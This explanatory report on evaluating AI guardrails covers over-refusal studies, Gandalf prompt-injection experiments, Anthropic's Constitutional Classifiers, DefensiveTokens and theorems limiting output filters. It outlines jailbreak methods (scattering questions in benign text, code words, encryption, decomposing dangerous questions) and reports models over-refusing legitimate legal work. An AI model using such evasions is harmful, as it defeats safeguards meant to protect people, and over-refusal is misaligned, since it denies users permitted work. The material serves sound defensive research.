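The clearest evidence of what benchmarks miss comes from criminal law. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They first gave the models 1,000 prompts from five OR-Bench categories, including violence and sexual content, then asked them to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. They ran each test with and without a sentence identifying the user as legal counsel at a national supreme court. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

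| Model | OR-Bench, no role stated | OR-Bench, court role | Judgments, no role stated | Judgments, court role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 13.2% | 18.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 21.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Gemma refused more often than Llama on OR-Bench. On the judgments, Gemma refused almost nothing, while Llama refused more than two thirds of the paragraphs once the user had stated a role. A court that chose between them by OR-Bench results would have chosen the wrong model. OR-Bench also consists mostly of questions, while the judgments test supplies a text to work on, but a general benchmark cannot correct for that difference.

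Guides to writing prompts often advise users to say who they are, but here an honest lawyer who did so got more refusals. Kucherenko and colleagues put the increase at 2 to 20 times. Across all five categories in English, the increases are smaller, between 1.2 and 2.6 times for the two legal roles they tried, and for Qwen3 they are slight. The largest increase came in French, where Apertus went from refusing 1.4% of the OR-Bench prompts to 25.1%. In German, the same model rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%. A Swiss court that tested only in German would have missed the problem its French-speaking staff would face.

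These studies used open models, most of them small, and many have since been replaced. The refusal rates they measured may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Results also varied between tasks, languages and user descriptions, which is a reason to test any model locally.

### How many requests to test

A test that finds no false blocks does not prove that the rate is zero. Let p be the true false-block rate and n the number of independent legitimate requests in the test. The chance that all of them pass is

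(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, the chance of no false blocks is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A filter with a higher false-block rate would be even less likely to produce a clean result, so zero false blocks in about 3,000 requests supports a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. In general, a clean test needs about 3/p requests to support a rate below p at that confidence. If the filter wrongly blocks one request, the firm needs a test of about 4,700 requests to support a rate below 0.1%.

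Small tests leave much uncertainty. Pfister and colleagues found no false blocks when they tested GPT-4o mini with the short defensive instruction on borderline prompts, but there were at most 60 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-block rate still extended to 6%.

The calculation assumes independent requests. If 3,000 requests come from 30 email threads, a filter triggered by one client's name may block a hundred of them or none, so the test provides far less information than 3,000 independent requests would. Rewording the same request many times has a similar effect. The firm should spread its sample over employees, clients and weeks.

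The firm may be unable to collect 3,000 requests for a rare function. At 2% of use, scheduling would reach 3,000 requests only after 150,000 in total. The firm can instead test the session completion rate (SCR) directly. To support an SCR above 95% at 95% confidence, it needs only 59 independent sessions without a block, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A limit of 0.1% per step is worth testing only if the firm plans to use the filter in long tasks, where false blocks compound.

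### Attackers who try again

Many tests of protection report the share of single attacks that succeed. This can be misleading because attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the system resists 98% of attempts but only 36% of attackers who make 50. The attacker failure rate (AFR) counts attackers instead:

AFR = attacker sessions that end without a successful exploit / all attacker sessions.

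If every session contains a single attack, the AFR is one minus the usual success rate.

Real attackers also learn from each reply, so a fixed list of known attacks doesn't reproduce their behaviour. Pfister and colleagues argue that such lists give overly optimistic results, partly because model providers already block many of the attacks in them. They collected attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password from a chatbot. In October and November 2024, they randomly assigned about 15,000 players to one of three models and one of three applications, and varied the order of the middle defences. Entering the correct password proves that an attack worked. Many other tests record only whether a prompt looks malicious, so a defence can score well by catching obvious attempts while missing subtle ones that succeed.

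The table combines the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot. The word check and the second model each ran with the short instruction.

| Defence | False blocks, ordinary prompts | False blocks, borderline prompts | AFR | Average attempts by successful attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 0.3% | 1.8% | 20% | 4.7 |
| Check for forbidden words | 3.4% | 26.3% | 43% | 16.4 |
| Second model checks the exchange | 0.5% | 3.5% | 39% | 13.9 |
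| Long defensive prompt | 0.2% | 3.5% | 93% | 33.9 |
| Long prompt and both checks | 1.9% | 26.3% | 78% | 86.6 |

The long prompt made the answers 15% shorter. A deployer who measured only SCR and AFR would have missed this, and the prompt would have appeared to offer strong protection with almost no loss of utility. The figures also do not show that system prompts are better than filters in general, because the researchers put more work into the long prompt than into the second model's instructions.

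The last row looks wrong because the combined defence includes the long prompt yet has a lower AFR than the long prompt alone. This is probably because players could attempt the combined defence only after beating all the others, so it faced more skilled attackers. An AFR therefore depends on the attackers as well as the defence, and a deployer can compare two AFRs only if the groups of attackers were similar.

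The AFR also depends on how persistent the attackers are. A session counts as a failure when the player gives up, and some players soon lose interest. Even with no defence, when the chatbot would reveal the password if asked, the AFR was 11%. Someone who expects to steal something valuable will keep trying for longer than someone playing a free game. A tester should therefore state how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and how many attempts they made.

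Players who could adapt beat every type of defence in at least some versions of the game, though nobody beat the combined defence when it guarded GPT-4o mini as a general chatbot. All three models are now old, and extracting a password is a narrow task, so the exact rates won't carry over to the consulting firm's assistant. The firm should still use the same method, which is to give skilled testers the finished system, let them see its replies, and have them keep trying.

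Replaying old attacks against a new system is easier than collecting new ones, but it is a weaker test. Pfister and colleagues sent GPT-4o prompts that players had written for earlier models. They acknowledge that this test wasn't adaptive, since nobody had adjusted the prompts to GPT-4o's replies. Success was also hard to judge. More answers passed without a detected block than with the older models, but many of these answers withheld the password without using a typical refusal phrase. Counting every unblocked answer as an exploit would therefore have underestimated GPT-4o's protection.

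A clean attack test also supports a weaker conclusion than a clean utility test, because attackers adapt to the defence. Next month's searches will probably resemble this month's, so 3,000 successful requests are good evidence about the next 3,000. If 300 independent attacker sessions all fail, the firm can infer a success rate below about 1% for attackers of that kind, but it learns little about later attackers with better methods.

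### Weighting exploits by severity

AFR counts every exploit equally. Suppose 200 testers attack each of two versions of the email assistant. Ten testers get the first version to write something rude, so its AFR is 95%. Only two succeed against the second version, so its AFR is 99%, but both get it to send a confidential contract to an outsider. The second version has the higher AFR even though its failures are much worse for the firm.

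Pfister and colleagues treat all exploits as equally severe but suggest that deployers weight them by severity and by how likely attackers are to use them. If the firm gives a rude message a weight of 1 and a leaked contract a weight of 100, the first version scores 10 and the second 200. These weights are guesses, so the firm should check whether reasonable changes to them would reverse the ranking. The second version remains worse as long as a leak has more than five times the weight of a rude message.

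A weighted total is unsuitable for severe vulnerabilities because enough small improvements elsewhere could offset one. If the firm has declared the disclosure of client documents unacceptable, it should report any exploit that discloses them separately, with the number of testers who looked for one. A single confirmed leak shows that the vulnerability exists, whatever the AFR.

### Measuring several guardrails on both sides

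A 2025 study compared guardrails, the filtering tools that companies add to language models, on usability, resistance to attack and delay. The researchers work for a company that sells guardrails, including some of those tested. They compared five open-source tools, five commercial services and four general language models acting as filters, each with three sets of instructions. They used five sets of prompts to test whether a tool let harmless requests through and another five to test whether it caught attacks.

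The tools' F1 scores combine missed cases and false alarms in one number from 0 to 1. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1 on three of the harmless sets, but only 0.01, 0.08 and 0.16 on three of the attack sets. Its high usability is therefore much less impressive, because a filter that blocks almost nothing rarely blocks harmless input.

The paper concludes that every gain in protection reduces usability or speed. Some of its results fit this well. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason through each case before deciding raised its score on one attack set from 0.78 to 0.90, but lowered its score on harmless prompts that look harmful from 0.96 to 0.82 and lengthened the average check on harmless requests from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took almost 8 seconds per harmless request when it reasoned this way. The consulting firm allows 10 seconds for a whole search, so that check alone would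 use most of the time.

Other results from the same test count against the general claim. Giving Gemini more detailed rules, without asking it to reason, raised its score on all five attack sets by 0.03 to 0.09. Its scores on the harmless sets hardly changed, with the largest drop under 0.01, and the delay changed by less than 0.2 seconds. When a filter's instructions are poor, better ones can improve protection with little effect on harmless inputs or delay. Deployers face an unavoidable trade-off only after they have made the easy improvements.

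The product ranking should be read with caution because the authors have a commercial interest in it and their own service does well. This interest matters less when comparing two sets of instructions for the same outside model. The scores also can't be compared directly with a minimum utility bound, because F1 does not give the false-block rate and none of the ten test sets contains the firm's own requests.

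### Why most blocked requests may be legitimate

A filter with a low false-block rate can still block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a public assistant receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are malicious, and its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks 900 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 92% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

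| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 900 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

About 92% of the blocked requests (9,990 of 10,890) are legitimate. The filter is fairly accurate on each kind of request, but legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on legitimate requests produces more blocks than the attacks do.

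Better detection barely changes this share. If the filter caught every malicious request, 91% of the blocks would still fall on legitimate users. With the original detection rate, cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would reduce the share to about 53%. The share also depends on how common attacks are. If 10% of requests were malicious, as they might be during a concentrated attack, the original filter would block 90,000 malicious requests and 9,000 legitimate ones, so only 9% of the blocks would fall on legitimate users.

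In the first case, a deployer who suspends an account after a single block would mostly suspend innocent users. Reviewers who read the blocked requests would see eleven legitimate ones for each attack, and might start approving requests without much thought.

The filter can still be a good choice despite the 92%. If each false block wastes half a minute, the 9,990 false blocks waste about 83 hours in total. That loss is small if the 900 blocked attacks would have leaked medical records, but large if they would have produced rude poems. Whether the assistant is still useful enough to run depends on a different figure, the SCR.

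## Choosing the strictest setting that still meets the bound

Suppose the consulting firm has tested three filters for its email assistant and needs a rule for choosing one. For each filter, it has recorded the AFR (the share of attackers who fail) and the SCR (the share of legitimate sessions that finish without a block). Filter A is lenient, C is strict, and B is in between.

### A weighted sum or a minimum

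Pfister and colleagues combine protection and utility in a single score:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Q is protection, measured by the AFR, and R is utility, measured by the SCR. The weight λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much utility counts. The deployer chooses λ and then takes the option with the highest V.

| Filter | AFR | SCR | V at λ = 0.5 | V at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.795 | 0.678 |
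| B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.870 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.932 |

B scores best at λ = 0.5 and C at λ = 0.2. But C interrupts 30% of legitimate sessions, so it isn't worth running if the firm has set a minimum SCR of 0.90. The best-scoring setting changes from B to C when λ falls below about 0.36, so choosing 0.3 instead of 0.4 could leave the firm without a working assistant.

The alternative is to maximise Q subject to R ≥ Rₘᵢₙ, the minimum utility bound. With a minimum SCR of 0.90, the firm discards C and picks B, which protects better than A. If the firm also requires an AFR of at least 0.95, no option qualifies, and it must change the system, change its requirements or decide not to deploy. The weighted sum would still have selected an option, because some option always has the highest score.

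A minimum is also easier to set than λ. Choosing λ = 0.2 means giving up four percentage points of SCR for each point of AFR gained, and few managers could say whether that trade-off is right. They can more easily judge whether an assistant that interrupts one session in ten would still save their staff time.

The weighted sum can also miss a good option at every value of λ. Suppose the firm would accept an SCR as low as 0.80 and tests a fourth filter, D, with an AFR of 0.90 and an SCR of 0.82. The constrained rule selects D, the most protective filter that meets the minimum. But D never has the highest weighted sum, because it scores higher than B only when λ is below about 0.28 and higher than C only when λ is above about 0.43.

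A weighted sum makes more sense when the deployer can express both losses in the same unit, as Pfister and colleagues assume. If the worst a shop's chatbot can do is give away a £10 voucher, the shop can estimate the cost of exploits and lost sales and minimise the total. A weighted sum is also useful after the firm has applied its minimums. If two remaining filters differ in AFR by less than the margin of error, the firm should choose the more useful one.

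### Fixing one error rate and minimising the other

Statisticians have used the constrained rule since the 1930s, when Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson applied it to hypothesis tests. The statistician fixes the highest acceptable rate of rejecting a true hypothesis, then looks for the test that least often fails to reject a false one. For a filter, the hypothesis is that a request is legitimate, so the designer limits the rate of false blocks and then minimizes missed attacks.

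Neyman and Pearson also proved that if the statistician knows exactly how likely each observation is under both hypotheses, the best test rejects when the ratio of the two likelihoods passes a threshold. A deployer never knows this about attacks, because attackers adapt, so its rate of missed attacks is only the best it could achieve against the attacks it had available.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic set the thresholds of two filters this way, without using the statisticians' name for it. One filter checked the user's input and the other the model's output. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false blocks. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-block rate for longer conversations,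 and the rate for single questions could not exceed 5%. On OR-Bench, the benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, the filters could add at most 5 percentage points.

These limits are much looser for the prompts in OR-Bench than for longer conversations. This is reasonable if most users rarely send such prompts, but a toxicology department would need a stricter limit.

### How a threshold produces operating points

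Lowering a filter's blocking threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate requests, so a single classifier can run at a range of operating points. The figures below are invented.

| Block at a score of | AFR | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.998 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

With a minimum SCR of 0.90, the firm would choose 0.5 from this table. A stricter threshold between 0.5 and 0.3 may also meet the minimum, but the closer SCR gets to 0.90, the less sure the firm can be that it does, because the measured SCR is an estimate. If 450 of 500 test sessions finish, the measured SCR is 0.90 with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the true SCR could be below the minimum. The firm would do better to stay at 0.5, where the estimate is comfortably above it. It should also check its choice on new sessions, because the threshold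 that looked best in one test may have done so by chance.

A single threshold for the whole assistant can be no stricter than the most fragile required function allows. Suppose summarising falls below its minimum at any threshold under 0.6, while search still meets its minimum at 0.4. A common threshold of 0.6 leaves search less protected than it could be. If the application knows which function an employee is using, the firm can set a separate threshold for each.

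Changing the threshold trades one error for the other, but a better classifier can reduce both. To compare classifiers fairly, a tester should set them to the same false-block rate and see which catches more attacks. Sharma and colleagues did this with classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more, and that more training data also helped.

How a filter uses its scores also matters. Sharma and colleagues' output filter scores an answer after each token and stops it as soon as one score passes the threshold. One stray score can therefore cut off a harmless answer, and a longer answer has more chances of being cut off this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a successor from the same company, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens. With the false-block rate held at 0.1% on WildChat, averaging reduced the share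 of attacks that got through. Averaging over many more tokens made the filter worse.

### Combining filters

A deployer with two filters can block a request when either one flags it or only when both do. Suppose each filter flags 80% of attacks and 1% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent. If either flag is enough, the system blocks 1 − 0.2², or 96%, of attacks and about 2% of legitimate requests. If both flags are required, it blocks only 0.8², or 64%, of attacks, but also only 0.01% of legitimate requests. The deployer could then lower both filters' flagging thresholds to catch more attacks.

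The benefit depends on the filters making different mistakes, since two filters that always agree are no better than one. Pfister and colleagues tested this with the three middle defences from Gandalf: the word check, the second model and the long prompt. They took the last prompt from each player's session, removed those that a one-sentence instruction could stop, and sent the rest to all three defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three defences, so they were catching different attacks.

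The two rules gave very different results.

| Rule | AFR | SCR, borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Any defence blocks | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| All three must block | 0.15 | 0.99 |

A help desk with many such prompts and a minimum SCR of 0.90 could not use the first rule, and the second would stop few attackers. Each of the three defences can either flag a message or not, which gives eight patterns. A rule can block or allow each pattern, so there are 256 possible rules. Pfister and colleagues searched them all for the highest V. At λ = 0.75, the best rule scored 0.85, compared with 0.68 when any defence could block and 0.78 when all had to. It allowed messages that only the word check flagged, which makes sense because that check wrongly blocked so many borderline prompts.

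A deployer could run the same search with a minimum SCR, keeping the rule with the highest AFR among those that meet it. This would require more data than Pfister and colleagues had, because with 256 rules and only 60 borderline prompts, the winning rule's score may be partly due to luck.

### Narrower tasks

Pfister and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot with a narrower task is easier to defend. Players attacked a general chatbot, a tool that only summarised text, or a chatbot that could discuss only wizards. The table shows how many levels of the game the average player solved.

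| Application | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Summarising only | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| Wizards only | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |

Players made less progress against both narrower applications with every model. But the narrower applications did not do better at every level. With GPT-4o mini, the word check had an AFR of 66% in the general chatbot, 55% in the summariser and 41% in the wizard chatbot. The check differed between applications, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a narrower task.

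The experiment also doesn't show how much the restrictions affect legitimate users, because the researchers sent their harmless prompts only to the general chatbot. The wizard chatbot's word check probably blocked many legitimate requests, since it rejected every message that didn't contain "wizard". A user who asked who taught Merlin magic would have got a refusal. Narrowing the task loses no required utility if it excludes only functions that nobody needs, but the rule that enforces the narrower task can still block requests within it.

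### Limits that build up over a session

An attacker often triggers a defence several times before finding a prompt that works. Pfister and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive defence that counts the blocked messages in a session and closes the session once the count reaches a limit. They tested it on sessions in which the attacker's last prompt succeeded and none of the three middle defences blocked that prompt. With the combined defence and a limit of three, it closed 75% of these sessions before the attacker succeeded.

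Legitimate users can reach the limit too. If a session has L messages and each has an independent chance p of a false block, the chance that it stays open is the chance of fewer than T blocks:

Σ C(L, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to T − 1.

C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose which k messages are blocked. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 1.9% of ordinary prompts and 26.3% of borderline ones. Those rates give the following results for sessions of ten messages.

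| Session closes after | Ordinary sessions that stay open | Borderline sessions that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 83% | 5% |
| 2 blocks | 98.5% | 22% |
| 3 blocks | 99.9% | 49% |

A limit of three would therefore do almost no harm to ordinary users, but would lock out half of the users whose work resembles an attack. Pfister and colleagues use the share of sessions that stay open as their SCR. This is more lenient than counting only sessions with no blocks, because a user may lose two answers and still count as a success. The firm should check both figures against its minimums.

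The calculation probably understates the number of legitimate users who lose their session, because false blocks cluster. The count also gives little protection if an attacker can open a new session. The firm could count blocks per employee instead, but then an employee with unusual work would reach the limit sooner.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic found a setting for its classifiers that was usable for a public chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it.

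The first version was a prototype built for protection. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None submitted a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. The email assistant could not meet the minimum for search or scheduling with a refusal rate near that. The classifiers also took a lot of compute to run, since they were built from the same model they guarded.

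For the revised version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, over 95% of jailbreak attempts failed with the filters, compared with 14% without them.

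The drop from 44% to 0.38% overstates the improvement, because the revised filters covered only chemical weapons. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The evidence of protection also differs, since the attackers had tried to break the prototype, while the revised version was evaluated with automated tests. False blocks also increased more for questions about chemistry.

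Later attackers found weaknesses in the two-filter design. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a forbidden question through harmless text, or get the model to answer in code words that look innocent when read without the question. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions in a science benchmark correctly, but 32% and 49% under two of the attacks.

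The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It made code words easier to catch but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of filters. They then put a classifier that needs little compute in front of a better one. The first checked all traffic and passed about 10% to the second, which determined whether to block it. This works like the rule that both filters must flag an exchange, with the first set to flag very readily so that few attacks get past it.

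The final version replaced the lightweight first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation and passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system then combined their scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination worked well partly because the two made less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers did. On its own, though, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

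The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost, relative to the two-filter system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 0.073% | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
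| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then combined scores | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

If Anthropic's limit on refusals were 0.1%, all four systems would qualify, and the constrained rule would select the last because it had the fewest vulnerabilities per query. That system refuses slightly more requests than the two before it, but this doesn't matter if the limit is right. Its refusal rate was measured over a month in which it flagged requests in real traffic without blocking them. Some of the flagged requests were presumably attacks, so the false-block rate may be lower. Even at the measured 0.05% per request, about 97.5% of 50-step tasks would finish if blocks were independent.

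The evidence on cost and refusals is strong, but the ranking on protection is less certain. The two-filter system had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, a rate that would give 3.7 in 198,000. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would still be about 12%. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the last test found a jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for the previous system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

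### Protection that a developer can switch off

Anthropic's filters check all traffic, so every user experiences some of their drawbacks. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that a developer can add to some requests and leave out of others. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The model's provider creates a few extra tokens and adjusts their numbers until placing them before a request makes the model ignore instructions hidden in documents. The rest of the model stays the same, so a request without the extra tokens gets the same answer as before.

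Chen and colleagues tested five such tokens on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On the largest set of attacks, with 31,000 samples, the average success rate was 0.24% with the tokens, compared with about 27% without a defence and over 11% with each of three defences based on ordinary prompts. The tokens were much less effective against attackers who used the model's internal calculations to optimise their text, reducing the success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%.

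The number of tokens also works as a setting. Utility was measured as the share of answers that a judging model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, and protection by how often simple hidden instructions succeeded.

| Tokens | Falcon3 7B, answers preferred | Falcon3 7B, attacks that succeed | Qwen2.5 7B, answers preferred | Qwen2.5 7B, attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.7% | 84.6% | 32.7% | 93.3% |
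| 1 | 29.4% | 70.2% | 33.7% | 38.9% |
| 5 | 29.2% | 4.8% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 28.3% | 0.5% | 31.9% | 2.9% |

With a minimum of 29% on the first measure, a developer using Falcon3 would choose five tokens, because twenty would give better protection but fall below the minimum. For Qwen2.5, twenty tokens are worse than five on both measures, so a developer wouldn't choose twenty under either the weighted sum or the constrained rule. More restriction doesn't always give more protection, so a developer should measure each setting.

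Utility fell more on another test, where Qwen2.5's answers were preferred to Llama 3's 54.1% of the time without the tokens and 50.5% of the time with five of them. A developer can limit such a loss by adding the tokens only to requests that need protection. The consulting firm could add them when its assistant summarises messages from strangers, and omit them when an employee asks for a draft based only on the employee's own notes.

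How well this choice works depends on the firm's knowledge of where hostile text might appear. Notes an employee pasted from a client's email could contain a hidden instruction, and without the tokens the model would have no added defence against it. Three of the assistant's four functions regularly read other people's messages, so the firm could leave the tokens out of relatively few requests. It would also need a model whose provider supplies the tokens, or one it can train itself.

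DefensiveTokens protect well-meaning users from hostile documents, so they could not replace Anthropic's classifiers, which guard against hostile users. A provider usually cannot tell in advance which users are hostile.

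## What output filtering cannot guarantee once a model must be useful

The results for Anthropic's classifiers cover only the attackers who tried to beat them. A deployer who has declared a harm unacceptable wants assurance that no output with the forbidden meaning gets through, whoever is asking. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems that limit when a filter can provide this assurance. Each theorem applies only if its assumptions hold, so a deployer has to check them against its own system.

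### Permitting everything or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues published the first of these theorems in 2023. They proved that if users may know any reversible re-encoding and the model can apply it, a filter that judges meaning from the output alone must either permit every string or block every string.

A reversible re-encoding replaces strings with other strings so that anyone who knows the method can recover the original. A cipher that swaps each letter for another is a simple example. Encoded instructions for tax fraud are still instructions for tax fraud if the reader can decode them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require that a rule forbidding a text for its meaning also forbid any encoded version the recipient can decode.

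They also assume that outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice, and that the filter has no information about which re-encodings the user knows. The proof then takes five steps:

1. Suppose that the permissible set P contains some strings but not all.
2. Take a permitted string *a*, such as "The meeting is on Tuesday", and a forbidden string *b*.
3. One possible re-encoding swaps *a* and *b* and leaves every other string alone.
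4. If the model outputs *a*, it may have started from *b* and applied this re-encoding, and the user may know how to reverse it.
5. The filter receives the same characters in both cases, so it can be sure of stopping *b* only by forbidding *a* as well. But *a* was permitted, which is a contradiction.

P must therefore be empty or contain every string.

The proof is valid, but the swap in step 3 would be useless to an attacker, because anyone who knew it would already have *b*. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers rarely know the permitted outputs in advance and would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like nonsense, so a deployer could block it with a rule about the text's form, but that rule would also block staff who work with encoded files. Filters that judge meaning may do worse, since Glukhov and colleagues also describe an encrypted exchange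 in which other models did not recognise GPT-4 Turbo's unsafe replies as harmful.

The theorem also rules out only a filter that is guaranteed to catch every forbidden output. It allows one that misses one forbidden output in a million, which many deployers would accept.

The theorem does not cover a filter that checks the request together with the answer, because the request may contain the instruction to re-encode. Glukhov and colleagues have a separate argument that covers such filters. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has a particular behaviour, so no filter can correctly judge every program that a user submits or a model writes. Strictly, this holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory, and an attacker may be unable to find the cases that a filter gets wrong. Virus detection has nevertheless remained difficult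 on real computers.

### How much one reply can carry

The all-or-nothing theorem doesn't apply to rules about the form of an output, but these rules don't stop information from getting out. A model needs at least two permitted outputs to be of any use, and Glukhov and colleagues show that two are enough to leak information. Computers store all text as a sequence of zeros and ones. If one permitted output stands for zero and the other for one, each reply can reveal one digit, or bit, of a forbidden text. The researchers conclude that only a filter that permits a single output prevents this.

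By the same reasoning, a choice among N permitted outputs can carry up to log₂ N bits per reply. A fixed refusal counts as one of the N, since the user can tell it apart from the others. The table applies this to an email of 1,800 characters, which is 14,400 bits at eight bits per character.

| Permitted outputs | Most bits per reply | Fewest replies to reveal the email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |
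| 2 | 1 | 14,400 |
| 40 | 5.3 | About 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | About 720 |

Expanding the approved set from forty sentences to a million makes the leak less than four times as fast, whereas a single free-text reply could contain the whole email. An approved-output set doesn't prevent the leak, but it helps because somebody would probably notice an assistant that answered 2,700 strange requests in a row. The figures assume that the model follows the attacker's instructions without a mistake and that no input filter blocks them.

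An attacker may not need a code. Glukhov and colleagues describe mosaic prompts, in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses. A filter can judge each output correctly and still fail to prevent the result, because it never receives the outputs together.

Attackers can assemble forbidden output from permitted pieces only if they know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. For example, a model that may output any letter of the alphabet doesn't help an attacker, who would already have to know the forbidden text to put the letters in order. The danger is greater when the structure is common knowledge but producing the pieces takes expertise.

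### A cap on expected leakage

If harmless replies can add up to something forbidden, a deployer needs to measure how much each reply contributes. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after a conversation with the model:

leakage = p_after × log₂(p_after / p_before)

A conversation that raises the attacker's confidence from 25% to 50% leaks 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. The first factor is the attacker's final confidence, so the same proportional rise leaks more when the attacker ends up more confident. A ninefold rise from 10% to 90% leaks 2.9 bits, while one from 0.1% to 0.9% leaks only 0.03 bits.

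The researchers used this measure to test an attack built from innocent-looking questions. They started with 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A safety filter flagged all of these questions when they were asked directly. A small model broke them into parts and put the parts to a larger model whose inputs and outputs were both filtered. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an established jailbreak method. The filters flagged the new attack 0.34 times on average and the jailbreak 1.15 times. On chemistry, the new method's advantage with the same attacker was not statistically significant, but a second attacking model did clearly better with the new method on both subjects.

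Glukhov and colleagues then propose a defence called information censorship, which caps the expected leakage of each reply at a chosen value ε. Their example of such a mechanism returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty reply. Let I_max be the worst-case leakage, meaning the most that any single question could be expected to leak to any of the attackers considered. The cap holds if

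t = min(ε / I_max, 1).

An empty reply is worthless to a legitimate user, so utility on the affected inputs falls to the fraction t of what it was. A deployer can also run the calculation backwards. If a function needs at least a share u of its original utility, then t must be at least u, and the cap can be no lower than

ε = u × I_max.

A deployer who requires a minimum utility must therefore accept a minimum leakage. The table shows three cases with an I_max of 0.5.

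| What the deployer fixes first | Cap per reply, ε | Share of real answers, t |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of at most 0.1 per reply | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Utility of at least 0.8 | At least 0.4 | At least 0.8 |
| Total leakage of 0.5 over ten replies | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The first two rows are incompatible, so a deployer would have to give one up or reduce I_max. In the third row, with a utility of 0.8, a single reply may leak 0.4, so a total budget of 0.5 covers only one reply. Even a utility of 0.8 is lower than it sounds, because only about 11% of ten-reply sessions would have no empty replies.

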